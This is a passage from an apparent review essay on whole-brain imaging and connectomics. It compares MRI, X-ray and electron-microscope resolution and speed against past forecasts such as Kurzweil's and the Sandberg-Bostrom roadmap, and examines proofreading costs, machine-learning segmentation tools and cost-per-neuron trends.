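X-rays pass through much thicker tissue than electrons do, so the tissue needs fewer cuts and fewer sections are lost. In 2008, X-ray microscopes could resolve details of 30 nm in samples up to 10 micrometres thick. A method for larger blocks resolved only about a micrometre, which is too coarse for synapses. Researchers have since imaged brain tissue at resolutions finer than 40 nm using synchrotrons, particle accelerators that produce very bright X-rays. Zanichelli and colleagues still class X-ray microscopy as an emerging technology.

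Combining X-rays with expansion might eventually resolve finer detail. *A First Step for Expansion X-Ray Microscopy* (2026) includes a calculation that tenfold expansion would reduce the effective voxel size from 300 nm to 30 nm, and twentyfold expansion would reduce it to 15 nm. But the experiment used a laboratory X-ray microscope and showed only cell bodies, which are hundreds of times wider than the thinnest axons. One difficulty is that expansion leaves gaps in the tissue. The diffuse glow of fluorescent labels compensates for these gaps, but X-ray images have no such glow.

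### Scanners for living brains

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) uses a strong magnet and radio pulses to detect a faint signal from hydrogen in the brain's water. In 2005, a routine scan of a whole living brain had voxels about 1 mm wide. In *T1-weighted in vivo human whole brain MRI dataset*, Lüsebrink, Sciarra and colleagues (2017) reached 0.25 mm in all directions by scanning one volunteer for a total of eight hours with a 7-tesla magnet. The tesla measures magnetic field strength, and most hospital scanners are 1.5 or 3 tesla.

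The strongest magnet yet used to scan people is Iseult in France, which operates at 11.7 T. The project began in 2001, and *In vivo imaging of the human brain with the Iseult 11.7-T MRI* (Boulant, Mauconduit and colleagues, 2024) reported its first images of living brains. The finest had voxels of 0.19 × 0.19 × 1 mm and took about five minutes. In 2026, *Design of an 8-Channel Transmit 32-Channel Receive 11.7T Head Coil* reported voxels measuring 0.2 mm on each side from a 25-minute scan. That is only slightly finer than the 2017 result. The scan took about a twentieth of the time, though it produced a different type of image.

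Those figures are for anatomical scans. Scans that follow bundles of nerve fibres are coarser, at 0.53 to 0.65 mm in *Submillimeter diffusion MRI using an in-plane segmented 3D multi-slab acquisition* (2025). Functional MRI typically uses 3 mm voxels, but a purpose-built 7 T machine described in *Next-generation MRI scanner designed for ultra-high-resolution human brain imaging at 7 Tesla* routinely gets 0.35 to 0.45 mm. A stronger magnet does not immediately make functional scans finer. The first whole-brain functional scans at 11.7 T, reported by Obriot, Amor and colleagues in *Human fMRI at 11.7T* (2026), had 1.2 mm voxels, and the team had to suppress vibrations in the scanner to get a stable signal.

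How badly Kurzweil's forecast failed depends on what he meant by resolution. In a 2003 talk reported by Ridley, in *Future to bring nanobots, expanded intelligence*, he said simply that the resolution of non-invasive brain scanning was doubling every year. But a magazine article from 2000, quoted in a mailing-list message by mez (2001), in *RE: trends in brain imaging*, gave the doubling as "per unit volume". On that reading, the number of voxels in a given piece of brain doubles each year, and the width of a voxel halves only every three years. Starting from 1 mm in 2005, the two versions give very different results:

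| Trend from 2005 | Voxel width in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Width halves every year | 0.0000005 mm (0.5 nm) |
| Voxels per unit volume double every year | 0.008 mm |
| Best result for a living human brain | 0.2 mm |

The actual improvement was fivefold in 21 years, so the width halved about every nine years. Even that overstates the pace, because it compares a routine scan in 2005 with a record in 2026. Some scans were already much finer by 2005. The source list for Kurzweil's chart, *Resolution of Noninvasive Brain Scanning*, includes a 2000 paper on images of the human head at 8 T, with "2K x 2K" in its title. Two thousand pixels across a 20-centimetre field would each be about 0.1 mm wide, narrower than the pixels Boulant and colleagues reported 24 years later. Pixel width does not account for slice thickness or image quality, so this comparison understates the progress since 2000, but it does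 not support a yearly doubling.

In the same 2003 talk, Kurzweil expected that tools would be able to show individual signalling in the brain within two or three years. If he meant scanners that work from outside the skull, none can do this yet. A 0.2 mm voxel is 250 to 1,000 times as wide as a synapse and has the volume of 6.4 trillion of the voxels the 2007 workshop asked for.

### Why MRI cannot close the gap

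Smaller voxels contain less water, so they give a weaker signal. Halving a voxel's width cuts its volume and its signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of eight. Averaging repeated scans improves the ratio only with the square root of the total scan time, so making up the loss takes 64 times as long. A 25-minute scan at 0.2 mm would become a 27-hour scan at 0.1 mm.

Stronger magnets resolve finer detail, but field strength has increased slowly. Boulant and colleagues compared images taken in equal times at 3, 7 and 11.7 T. The pixels were 0.5, 0.325 and 0.2 mm wide, in slices 1 mm thick, so nearly quadrupling the field made the pixels two and a half times finer. Human scanners had already reached 8 T in 1998, according to *Commissioning of the Iseult CEA 11.7 T whole-body MRI*, so the strongest field has increased by less than half in a quarter of a century. Better antennas and faster scanning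 methods have also improved resolution, and Boulant and colleagues thought their signal was strong enough for still finer images.

Movement is already a problem at the current resolution, and it spoiled about two-thirds of the high-resolution scans in the first Iseult study. Researchers can now track the head and adjust the scan in real time, and *Motion- and Field-Robust Mesoscopic Whole-Brain T2\*-Weighted Imaging at 7 and 11.7 T* suggests that a resolution of 0.1 to 0.2 mm is feasible. But the brain also changes shape slightly with each heartbeat, which is harder to correct than a movement of the whole head. Sandberg and Bostrom cited measurements in cats, in which the pulse moved the brain by 0.11 to 0.27 mm and breathing moved it by up to 0.95 mm.

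A dead brain does not move and can stay in the scanner much longer. Even so, the resolution in *7 Tesla MRI of the ex vivo human brain at 100 micron resolution* (Edlow, Mareyam and colleagues, 2019) was 0.1 mm, only twice as fine as the best result in a living person.

MRI resolution is also limited because the water molecules that produce the signal move during the measurement, and neither a longer scan nor a stronger magnet removes this limit. Sandberg and Bostrom put it at about 7.7 micrometres, some 150 times the width of the thinnest axons. Freezing the brain stops the movement, but then there is little reason to prefer MRI to an electron microscope. Sandberg and Bostrom saw no better way to scan from outside the skull, since light could not form a sharp image through the whole brain and X-rays strong enough to do so would harm the person.

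In his essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil expected future non-invasive scanners to resolve detail inside synapses, but he thought it would be more practical to send billions of microscopic scanning robots through the brain's capillaries. He expected this to be possible by about 2030. Scanning from so close would avoid most of MRI's problems. However, the yearly doubling was a trend in scanners outside the skull, so even if it continued, it would not show when anyone could build the robots.

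## How fast brain tissue can be imaged

Microscopes for dead tissue already resolve enough detail, so when a whole brain can be scanned depends on how fast they can image it. Imaging throughput is the number of voxels or cubic millimetres that an instrument images per unit of time at a stated resolution.

A throughput figure means little without the resolution, because halving the width of a voxel multiplies the number of voxels by eight. Collins, Huffman and Koene (2024), in *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*, calculated that a mouse brain contains about 86 × 10¹⁵ voxels at 18 nm. At 10 nm it contains nearly six times as many. They also discuss a light-sheet microscope, which lights up one thin plane of transparent tissue at a time and images a cubic millimetre in under 18 minutes, but with voxels 425 nm wide. Expanding the tissue 24-fold in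 each dimension would reduce the effective voxel width to 17.7 nm. The original cubic millimetre would then fill 13,824 cubic millimetres, and the same microscope would need 169 days to image it.

### The roadmap's sums

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom used 10 mm³ of visual cortex as their test case. They thought this was enough tissue to work out how certain cells come to respond to lines at a particular angle, a question neuroscientists had debated for decades.

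A voxel of 5 × 5 × 50 nm has a volume of 1,250 cubic nanometres, so 10 mm³ of tissue contains 8 × 10¹⁵ voxels. Microscopes that photograph the face of a block imaged about 100,000 voxels a second, because a whole block takes up only a light stain and a faint image needs a long exposure. At that speed, imaging 10 mm³ takes about 2,500 years, which the roadmap rounds to 2,000. Sections collected on tape can take a second, heavier stain, which raised the speed to a million voxels a second and cut the time to about 250 years (200 in the roadmap).

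Sandberg and Bostrom considered both times infeasible, but suggested that with sections on tape, a researcher could survey every section coarsely in a few days, then image finely only where the neurons of interest ran. Tracing a hundred or so neurons might require fine imaging of only a thousandth of the volume, which would take a few months. Hayworth, Morgan and colleagues wrote software for this kind of directed imaging, described in *Imaging ATUM ultrathin section libraries with WaferMapper* (2014). Their cutting machine could produce enough sections in a day for a petabyte of images, but their microscopes could take only about a terabyte a day, a thousandth as much.

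The roadmap's calculation for a human brain relies on the same idea. The brain contains 1.1 × 10²¹ voxels, and Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that a tenth of them would need fine imaging, since white matter and the insides of cell bodies could be scanned more coarsely. They imagined 1,000 microscopes with 1,000 beams each, and each beam imaging a million voxels a second. Together these would image 10¹² voxels a second and finish in 1.1 × 10⁸ seconds, or three and a half years. Imaging the whole brain finely would take 35 years. Cutting the brain would take another 1,000 machines three and a half years, if each worked ten times as fast as the Harvard prototype.

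### The thousand-beam forecast

In 2008, when no 1,000-beam microscope existed, the roadmap described one as "reachable within the next ten years", with each beam still imaging a million voxels a second. That amounts to a forecast that one machine would image a billion voxels a second by 2018. Sandberg and Bostrom expected the main impetus to come from chip manufacturers, who were developing multi-beam machines to draw finer circuits.

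Dividing the imaging among many weaker beams avoids a problem that Merkle missed in his 1989 plan. Each of his 1,000 microscopes would have had to image about 13 billion voxels a second. As *How innovations in methodology offer new prospects for volume electron microscopy* explains, a beam strong enough for that reduces the resolution because its electrons interfere with one another, and it can also charge the sample and make it drift.

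*High-resolution, high-throughput imaging with a multibeam scanning electron microscope* (Eberle, Mikula and colleagues, 2015) described a 61-beam Zeiss microscope. Each beam could image about 10 million voxels a second. A later model has 91 beams, each imaging about 40 million voxels a second. *Morphomics via Next-generation Electron Microscopy* (2021) also mentions a 196-beam instrument, which still has far fewer than 1,000 beams.

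Other engineers sped up imaging with cameras. A scanning microscope builds its image one point at a time, whereas a transmission microscope sends electrons through the whole field of view at once, and a camera records all the pixels together. The roadmap said this could in principle be many times faster, but that transmission microscopy was unlikely to handle large volumes because technicians had to collect the fragile sections by hand. It mentioned in passing that a tape with ready-made slots might help.

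Engineers later developed such a tape, and a team at the Allen Institute in Seattle built a production line around it. *A petascale automated imaging pipeline for mapping neuronal circuits* (Yin, Brittain and colleagues, 2020) describes the line's six transmission microscopes. The team bought them second-hand, all of a 1980s model, and added modern cameras and automatic controls. Each microscope cost about $250,000 with modifications, compared with about $4 million for a 61-beam machine.

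| Equipment | Date | Peak voxels per second | Typical rate with pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadmap's forecast: 1,000 beams at 1 million each | by 2018 | 1 billion | not specified |
| One 61-beam microscope, about 10 million per beam | 2015 | 450–610 million | 50–70 million |
| Six transmission microscopes with cameras | 2018 | 3 billion | 600 million, before downtime |
| One 91-beam microscope, about 40 million per beam | by 2019 | 3.6 billion | 100–200 million |

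The forecast was wrong about the number of beams but close on total peak speed. The 61-beam machine reached about half the predicted total three years early. The Allen Institute's six microscopes together passed the predicted total in 2018, and a single 91-beam machine had passed it by about 2019. Comparing peak speeds is fair because the roadmap's million voxels a second was also a peak speed, based on the exposure time for each voxel.

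The human-brain calculation also ignores the time microscopes spend stopped to move the sample, refocus, change sections and be repaired. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that, with these stops included, a 91-beam machine averages 100 to 200 million voxels a second, at most 6% of its peak rate. At that average, a thousand of these machines would need 17 to 35 years to image a tenth of a human brain at fine resolution.

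Imaging with a 61-beam machine can take far longer in practice than its quoted speed implies. *Large Volume Electron Microscopy and Neural Microcircuit Analysis* gives a time of about ten hours for a cubic millimetre. This looks like an arithmetic error, since the speed given in the same article, about 400 million voxels a second, works out at 36 days. Shapson-Coe and colleagues took 326 days to image about a cubic millimetre of human cortex with a 61-beam machine.

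These machines also show the danger of extrapolating from a burst of progress. Peak speed per microscope rose from a million voxels a second in 2008 to 3.6 billion by about 2019, doubling roughly every 11 months. Extending that trend would have predicted microscopes almost 90 times faster by 2025, but Zanichelli and colleagues still described the 91-beam machine as the state of the art that year. Engineers had achieved the earlier growth by using 91 beams instead of one and making each about 40 times faster, which gave no reason to expect that they could soon repeat those gains.

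### The MICrONS cubic millimetre

The largest job for the Allen Institute's microscopes was MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks), a programme of the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA. In Neuroscience News' *World’s Most Detailed Brain Map Built From a Grain of Brain Tissue*, Markowitz, a former IARPA manager who coordinated the work, says its purpose was to relate structure to function "at scales necessary to understand intelligence". The consortium formed in 2016 and planned to record neurons in a living mouse's visual cortex, then map the wiring of the same tissue. A cubic millimetre was about the smallest volume that might contain a complete local circuit.

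The team started with a pilot of about 0.003 mm³, which one microscope imaged in a week. For the full volume, researchers at Baylor College of Medicine filmed neural activity while the mouse watched videos. The Allen Institute then cut the tissue into more than 26,500 sections, each about 40 nm thick, and wound them onto seven reels. Cutting a cubic millimetre usually takes about a week.

Five of the six microscopes imaged the sections in 2018, working around the clock for almost six months. A microscope could hold 5,500 sections at a time and find any one of them by its barcode. It photographed each section as a mosaic of more than 5,000 overlapping images, with pixels about 4 nm wide. Software checked the images as they came in, and the team repeated about 10% of the imaging. Partway through, they fitted three microscopes with larger cameras, which roughly halved the time per section. The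 finished dataset takes up more than two petabytes.

At 4 × 4 × 40 nm, a cubic millimetre contains about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ voxels. To image it in six months, the five microscopes together had to average about 100 million voxels a second, a thirtieth of the peak speed of the upgraded six-microscope system. The five microscopes began with slower cameras and ran about 65% of the time. They also photographed the edges of neighbouring images twice so that software could join the images.

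The consortium published its main results in April 2025, about seven years after the imaging, which took half a year of the nine-year project. Microscopes ten times faster would have brought publication forward by only about five months, assuming the other steps took just as long.

### Ten cubic millimetres

For their roadmap's test case, Sandberg and Bostrom planned to image only a thousandth of a 10 mm³ volume at full resolution. That came to about 8 × 10¹² voxels, the amount of fine imaging they thought feasible in the near term. MICrONS covered a volume one-tenth as large but imaged all of that volume finely, producing about 200 times as many voxels.

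Two American projects are now attempting 10 mm³ of mouse brain in full. Both began under a $150 million programme that the US National Institutes of Health launched in 2023 to fund 11 projects over five years:

- A Harvard-led team has a $33 million project to image and proofread 10 mm³ of the hippocampus, a region important for memory. Zanichelli and colleagues expect about 25 petabytes of images. They report that changes in federal funding priorities seem to have affected the project in early 2025, but that the technical work appears to be continuing.
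- An Allen Institute team plans to image up to 10 mm³ along a loop that connects the cortex with deeper regions. It will use two 91-beam microscopes over five years.

On the original schedule, these projects would finish in about 2028, twenty years after the roadmap.

A whole mouse brain is about 50 times larger again. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics*, a summary of a 2023 report that the British medical charity commissioned, recommends mapping one within 10 to 15 years. According to Schons, the report estimates that imaging would take 20 microscopes about five years and cost $200 million to $300 million. Zanichelli and colleagues similarly calculate that twenty 91-beam machines would take four years at 200 million voxels a second. Elsewhere they say a five-year project would need 40 to 50 machines. If the Allen Institute's two microscopes do need five years for 10 mm³, imaging a whole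 mouse brain in the same time would take about 100 microscopes. The number needed will remain uncertain by a factor of about five until someone finishes a volume of this size.

Davi Bock's laboratory took the 21 million images behind a complete map of the fruit fly brain. He now has a $19 million effort to offer high-throughput electron microscopy to biologists with smaller projects, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). This would let more laboratories use the technology, but it would not necessarily increase the largest volume imaged.

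### Thirty thousand microscopes

Zanichelli and colleagues cite a Wellcome-commissioned report by Jefferis and colleagues (2023) for the estimate that imaging a human brain within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes at current effective speeds.

This is 300,000 microscope-years of work, whereas the roadmap's plan needed about 3,500. Most of the difference comes from two assumptions. The roadmap assumes that only a tenth of the brain needs fine imaging, which cuts the work by a factor of ten. It also assumes that each microscope images a billion voxels a second continuously, about eight times the average of 130 million for 30,000 microscopes working for ten years. The lower speed matches what current machines achieve. It is much less clear whether fine imaging of a tenth of the brain would be enough, because the largest projects have imaged their whole volumes finely.

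Zanichelli and colleagues put the price of an advanced electron microscope at $0.5 million to $10 million, so 30,000 of them would cost $15 billion to $300 billion. Maintenance could cost about the same amount every three to five years. Zanichelli and colleagues think better engineering could make imaging ten times faster, or possibly more. Forrest Collman, who worked on MICrONS, told The New York Times (2025) that his team had learned to cut very thin sections from an entire mouse brain. He was less hopeful about the human brain: "We are not going there anytime soon."

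Speed per dollar may be a better guide than speed per microscope. Collins and colleagues calculated how long $100 million worth of each type of microscope would take to image a mouse brain:

| Microscope | Price | Cubic millimetres per month | Mouse brain with $100 million of microscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen Institute transmission microscope | $250,000 | 0.028 | 3.75 years (400 microscopes) |
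| 61-beam scanning microscope | $4 million | 0.095 | 17.5 years (25 microscopes) |
| Princeton transmission microscope with a movable beam | $500,000 | 0.3 (projected) | 0.69 years (200 microscopes) |

The Princeton machine steers its beam across nine neighbouring fields before moving the sample, which removes eight of every nine pauses. Its figure leaves out downtime, but its developers expect it to run 65% of the time, so imaging a mouse brain would take one year. Even so, $100 million worth of these microscopes would take more than 1,600 years to image a human brain.

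Cutting the tissue into sections also takes time. Collins and colleagues estimate that 200 cutting machines with wider blades could section a mouse brain in under two days, but would need more than 11 years for a human brain.

### Faster imaging with light and X-rays

Some light and X-ray instruments image tissue thousands of times faster than an electron microscope, but the resolution of the fastest ones has so far been too low to trace every neuron.

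| Method | Demonstrated speed | Resolution in the original tissue | Fine enough for a full wiring map? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteenfold expansion with a standard confocal microscope | 0.001 mm³ in 6.5 hours | 20 nm laterally, 50 nm in depth | Yes |
| Twofold expansion with a light-sheet microscope that removes each layer after imaging it | A mouse olfactory bulb in 10 days | Voxels of 28 × 28 × 67.5 nm | No, it misses some dendrites and synapses |
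| ExA-SPIM, a light-sheet microscope for large expanded samples | A whole mouse brain in a day, at threefold expansion | About 330 nm laterally, 1,000 nm in depth | No |
| SYNAPSE, a group of synchrotrons using X-rays | 1 mm³ a minute | 300 nm | No |

The sixteenfold expansion method images only about 17 million voxels a second. At that rate it would image a cubic millimetre in about 285 days, slightly less time than the 61-beam electron microscope took, because its voxels are nearly five times larger by volume and the same tissue contains fewer of them. The comparison favours the light microscope, since the 285 days are extrapolated from a 6.5-hour session, while the electron microscope ran for most of a year.

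Collins and colleagues also calculate that $100 million worth of the light-sheet microscopes that remove each layer could image a mouse brain in about five days, and a human brain in 34 years. This assumes that researchers expand the tissue 4.5-fold instead of twofold, which would make the voxels small enough to trace neurons. These are the fastest figures in their comparison and among the most speculative. Nobody has yet combined the two techniques into a working system for mapping, there is no established way to cut expanded brains without losing tissue, and the calculation does not allow for downtime.

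The synchrotrons are also fast mostly because their voxels are large. If each voxel is 300 nm wide, 1 mm³ a minute is about 600 million voxels a second, similar to the 61-beam microscope's peak. The same volume contains 27,000 times as many voxels at 10 nm, so imaging it at the same voxel rate would take 19 days. X-ray methods that do resolve synapses are still too slow for whole brains, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

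SYNAPSE aims to map a human brain at 300 nm, which would show where cells are and where their long fibres run. At the current speed, this would take a little over two years of continuous imaging. The group's target for the next phase is 0.2 mm³ a second, which would cut the time to about ten weeks. The group has no plans to resolve synapses. Twentyfold expansion could in principle make the voxels small enough for this, but it would also increase the brain's volume 8,000 times, so imaging it would take about 1,500 years even at the faster speed.

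## The cost of reconstructing each neuron

Once imaging sped up, correcting segmentation errors became the most expensive part of making a large map. Machine learning, which no instrument trend included, has recently begun to reduce this cost very quickly.

### How small errors ruin a map

A segmentation network is trained on neurons that people have already traced. It estimates which neighbouring voxels belong to the same cell, usually for the whole volume at once, and another program groups those voxels into pieces. Flood-filling networks, which Michał Januszewski of Google and his colleagues introduced in 2018, trace one cell at a time. They start from a point inside the cell and extend the shape, using the part already filled in to determine what to add next. Zanichelli and colleagues count both designs among the best available.

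Even good software makes frequent mistakes on thin axons. *Connectomic reconstruction from hippocampal CA3 reveals spatially graded mossy fiber inputs* describes a slab of mouse brain in which the software traced an average of 108 micrometres of axon between errors. At that rate, an axon 10 millimetres long would contain about 93 errors. Suppose they are all splits, evenly spaced, and the axon has 1,000 synapses. The piece attached to the cell body would have only about 11 of them, so the map would omit 99% of the neuron's outgoing connections. Doubling the software's accuracy would raise the number of synapses on that piece to about 22.

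If errors occur at random, the chance of tracing an axon of length *L* without an error is *e*^(−*L*/*λ*), where *λ* is the average distance between errors. For a 50% chance of tracing the whole 10 mm axon correctly, *λ* has to be 14.4 mm, which is more than 130 times its value in the hippocampus slab.

Mergers add false connections, and their effects can compound. If the software fuses neuron A with B, and B with C, all three become one object. With just one random merger per neuron, about 80% of the neurons in a large volume would be fused into a single object. Programs therefore usually join two pieces only when the evidence is strong, which leaves many splits for people to repair.

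*Autoproof* (2025) reports that proofreaders usually cut apart false mergers first, then review the joins that the software rated likely but not certain, and finally attach the remaining loose fragments. Checking every part of a large segmentation would take too long, so teams aim for a chosen level of completeness. "Proofread" can therefore mean different things even within one project. By September 2024, people had made 1,046,656 edits to the MICrONS cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, according to *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, but some cells were much more complete than others because different studies needed different cells.

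### How much work proofreading takes

A project's binding constraint is the slow step that determines when the whole project finishes. Imaging for MICrONS took less than six months, but about seven years later people had fully proofread only about 2% of the neurons.

The human cortex sample, which took 326 days to image, shows the same imbalance. Shapson-Coe and colleagues' software, running on thousands of Google's specialised chips, identified about 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses. Expert reviewers then needed more than 3.5 hours to correct each neuron, and the original release included only 104 proofread cells. At 2,000 working hours a year, proofreading all 16,000 would take at least 28 person-years. Even then, many neurons would be incomplete, because the sample was only 170 micrometres thick and long axons run out of it.

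Fly neurons take much less time. Researchers from more than 50 laboratories and citizen scientists spent an estimated 33 person-years correcting the map of a female fly's brain, according to MRC LMB's *Whole brain connectome of fruit fly is most complex brain ever mapped*. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports about three million edits to that map, or roughly 21 per neuron. For a male fly's brain and nerve cord, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* reports that 29 experts spent an estimated 44 person-years over three years.

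| Tissue | Time per neuron | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Early dense reconstructions | 11.2 hours | Average for tracing by hand |
| Female fly brain | about 28 minutes | 33 person-years, 140,000 neurons |
| Male fly brain and nerve cord | about 32 minutes | 44 person-years, 166,000 neurons |
| Human cortex sample | over 3.5 hours | Time spent by expert reviewers |
| Mouse cortex, hardest cells | about 40 hours | Estimate for the local axon only |
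| Whole mouse brain | about 2.9 hours | 2023 estimate: 100,000 person-years, 70 million neurons |

The last row is from Wellcome's 2023 estimate of the labor needed to map a mouse connectome with the technology of the time. That labor is equivalent to nearly 7,000 people working full time for 15 years. The average per neuron is far below 40 hours because most neurons are easier to trace than the large cells of the cortex.

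Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, breaks the cost estimate down into $300 million for imaging, $800 million for aligning and segmenting the images, and $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading. Both Payne and Zanichelli and colleagues put proofreading at more than 95% of the total. That is slightly too high on these figures, which give a share of 86% if proofreading costs $7 billion and 95% if it costs $21 billion.

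The total also depends heavily on pay. Wellcome's figures imply $70,000 to $210,000 per person-year, whereas outsourced proofreaders cost about $10 an hour, or $20,000 a year. At that rate, 100,000 person-years would cost $2 billion, still more than imaging and segmentation combined.

### What machine learning changed

The largest reported improvement came from PATHFINDER, which Google Research released in 2025. The system proposes many ways of joining fragments into neurons, then uses a separate network that takes in a larger region to score how plausible each resulting shape is. This network learned from thousands of reconstructions that people had checked, so it can reject a join that produces an unlikely branching pattern even if the two ends fit together well. In tests on mouse cortex, PATHFINDER made about a tenth as many errors as the best earlier methods, and people could proofread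 up to 84 times as much tissue in the same time.

The 84-fold gain is relative to an unusually slow starting point. Schons gives the new speed as 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. If this means an hour of a person's time, the earlier speed was 800 cubic micrometres an hour, and a mouse brain would have taken about 275,000 person-years, nearly three times Wellcome's estimate. At the new speed it would take about 3,300 person-years, so the gain over Wellcome's estimate is about 30-fold.

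A later Google result supports this calculation. In *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping*, Januszewski and Rieger (2026) describe MoGen, a model trained on 1,795 mouse axons to generate artificial neuron shapes. Experts could not tell these shapes from real fragments. Adding them to PATHFINDER's training data reduced its errors by 4.4%, which they equate to saving 157 person-years of proofreading on a whole mouse brain. If proofreading time is proportional to the number of errors, the whole brain would take about 3,600 person-years, or six minutes per neuron.

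At the pay implied by Wellcome's estimate, 3,600 person-years would cost $250 million to $750 million. Proofreading would then be less than half the cost of a mouse map, and segmentation might be the most expensive step. But PATHFINDER's results come from unusually good images, and it may save less work on tissue with missing sections or poor staining. Image quality can make a large difference by itself. Zanichelli and colleagues report that better imaging and reconstruction in the hippocampus slab made proofreading its axons five times as efficient as in MICrONS. The same gain could cut the cost of proofreading a cortical axon from about $400 to $80.

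Protein barcodes avoid some of the errors by making neighbouring neurons look different. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, uses viruses and other genetic tools to make each cell produce a random combination of proteins. Researchers expand the tissue, stain it for several proteins at a time, and read the combination under a light microscope. Eighteen proteins, each present or absent, can form 2¹⁸ = 262,144 combinations. A mouse brain has about 270 times as many neurons, so the software also has to use a fragment's position and shape.

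Payne, Sheridan and colleagues (2025) released the method, called PRISM, with a pilot study in mouse hippocampus. It made tracing labelled neurons more accurate, but labelling every neuron is a separate problem. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, one of the better viruses for injection into the bloodstream reaches only 5–20% of the brain's cells. The proteins also spread unevenly within a cell, so the far end of an axon can appear to have a slightly different barcode from the cell body.

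Other tools automate individual decisions that proofreaders make. *Autoproof*, tested on the male fly, achieved 90% of the benefit of one standard proofreading procedure at 20% of the cost. It also automatically attached 200,000 loose fragments, work that would have taken one proofreader four years. *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics* (2025) describes software that finds errors from the three-dimensional shapes of neurons. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* used it to remove false mergers from the receiving cells, while people proofread all the sending cells. A tracing tool in *Probe-EM* (2026) reduced manual proofreading time by a third without additional training.

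In June 2026, *ConnectomeBench2* (2026) reported that a single network matched human accuracy in correcting splits and identifying mergers in mice, humans, zebrafish and flies. Its developers trained it on a collection of more than 716,000 decisions by expert proofreaders. Li and colleagues then tested models that handle both images and text on the same collection. A score of 50% is chance:

| Model | Split errors | Merge errors |
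|---|---|---|
| Three open models, after training on the collection | 94–95% | 90–91% |
| Specialised network, using the same images | 94% | 91% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, without examples (mouse and fly only) | 63–73% | 57–68% |

The trained models did worse on unfamiliar animals. After training on a smaller set from mice and flies, the best one scored 77% on mergers in human tissue. The test also points each model to a particular place, so it does not measure how many errors the model would miss elsewhere.

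A model that repaired 95% of the 93 splits in the 10 mm axon would still leave about five to correct. The average distance between errors would rise from 108 micrometres to about 2 mm, but the chance that the whole axon was correct would be about 1%.

Extrapolating the resolution or speed of microscopes would not have predicted these gains. Cheaper computers made them possible, since networks need a lot of computing, but the trend in computing prices cannot be used to predict when someone will invent a better network or collect enough corrected neurons to train it. In 1989, Merkle extrapolated the price of computing and expected that analyzing a whole human brain would cost $34 million in twenty years. Wellcome estimates that segmenting and aligning a mouse brain, which is about 3,000 times smaller than a human brain, would cost more than 20 times as much.

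### The cost curve

Zanichelli and colleagues plot the cost per finished neuron since the first connectome, in 2025 dollars. The figures cover the whole process, including preparation, imaging and proofreading. The cost fell from about $16,500 for the worm in 1986 to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. That is a 165-fold fall in 39 years, so the cost halved about every 5.3 years.

A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, so a $1 billion map requires a cost of about $14 per neuron. If the cost keeps halving every 5.3 years from $100 in 2025, it will reach the following targets on these dates:

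| Target | Cost per neuron | Date |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion mouse map | $14 | 2040 |
| One dollar per neuron | $1 | 2060 |
| $10 billion human map | $0.12 | 2077 |
| $1 billion human map | $0.01 | 2094 |

E11 Bio is aiming for a much faster fall in cost. According to Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains*, its goal is a mouse connectome for $100 million within five years, or about $1.40 per neuron. The cost would have to halve every ten months to fall from $100 per neuron in 2025 to that level in 2030.

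Zanichelli and colleagues also expect costs to fall faster than they have since 1986, mainly because automation is replacing the most expensive labour, but they do not claim to know the rate. Every correction a person makes also becomes training data for the next network, which then leaves fewer errors for people to correct. AI's progress in other fields adds to their optimism. They see barcoding as an alternative if software cannot automate reconstruction from greyscale images alone.

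Recent figures support them. Early dense reconstructions took 11.2 hours per neuron, according to a 2018 paper cited by Zanichelli and colleagues, while the fly brain map published in 2024 took about 28 minutes. Over those six years, the time per neuron halved about every 16 months. The 5.3-year average therefore combines a long period of manual tracing with a short period of rapid automation, and may not describe either period well.

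However, automating proofreading alone cannot keep the total cost falling at this rate. On Wellcome's figures, a mouse brain would still cost $1.1 billion to image, align and segment if proofreading were free. That is about $16 per neuron, slightly above the $14 target. Payne expects light microscopes to cut imaging costs to a tenth, and more efficient networks to make segmentation 10 to 100 times cheaper. Schons thinks the first mouse map might cost a few hundred million dollars once proofreading is essentially automated. But he doubts that AI will speed up every step equally, because much of the process involves handling tissue, and chemistry and physics limit how fast that can go.

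The curve is a weak basis for any of these dates. It draws on only three projects, on a worm, a fly and a fish, and experts' estimates of current costs. The first and last points largely determine the halving time, and the last is uncertain because proofreading of the larval zebrafish was still under way in 2025. The $100 figure is therefore partly an estimate of what a finished neuron will cost. For rodents, Schons puts proofreading alone at about $1,000 per neuron. If the cost starts there and halves at the same rate, the $1 billion mouse map is delayed from 2040 to about 2057.

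The fall in the cost of genome sequencing is easier to interpret. Sequencing a human genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and about $1,000 by the late 2010s, halving roughly every year. The product also stayed much the same, whereas worm and mouse neurons take very different amounts of work to reconstruct.

A mouse brain has about eight times as much tissue per neuron as a larval zebrafish brain. For a mouse map to cost $1 billion, the cost per neuron has to fall sevenfold from the current zebrafish level, but the cost per cubic millimetre has to fall about 55-fold. Between the worm and the zebrafish, the cost per cubic millimetre fell only about 20-fold, halving every nine years. At that rate, the cost of a mouse map would fall to $1 billion in about 2077.

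That date is no more reliable than 2040, because the worm's volume includes its whole body. If nervous tissue made up only a tenth of that volume, the date would be about 2055. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that a precise historical trend is "not currently feasible", because projects differ in image quality, computing power and what they try to reconstruct. They suggest that future projects report their errors, computing and hours of human labour per cubic micrometre.

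## How many neurons can be recorded at once

A wiring map comes from dead tissue, but a working model of a circuit also needs measurements from living neurons. Two neuroscientists published a trend line for the number of neurons that researchers can record at once, and enough time has passed to test it.

### A doubling every seven years

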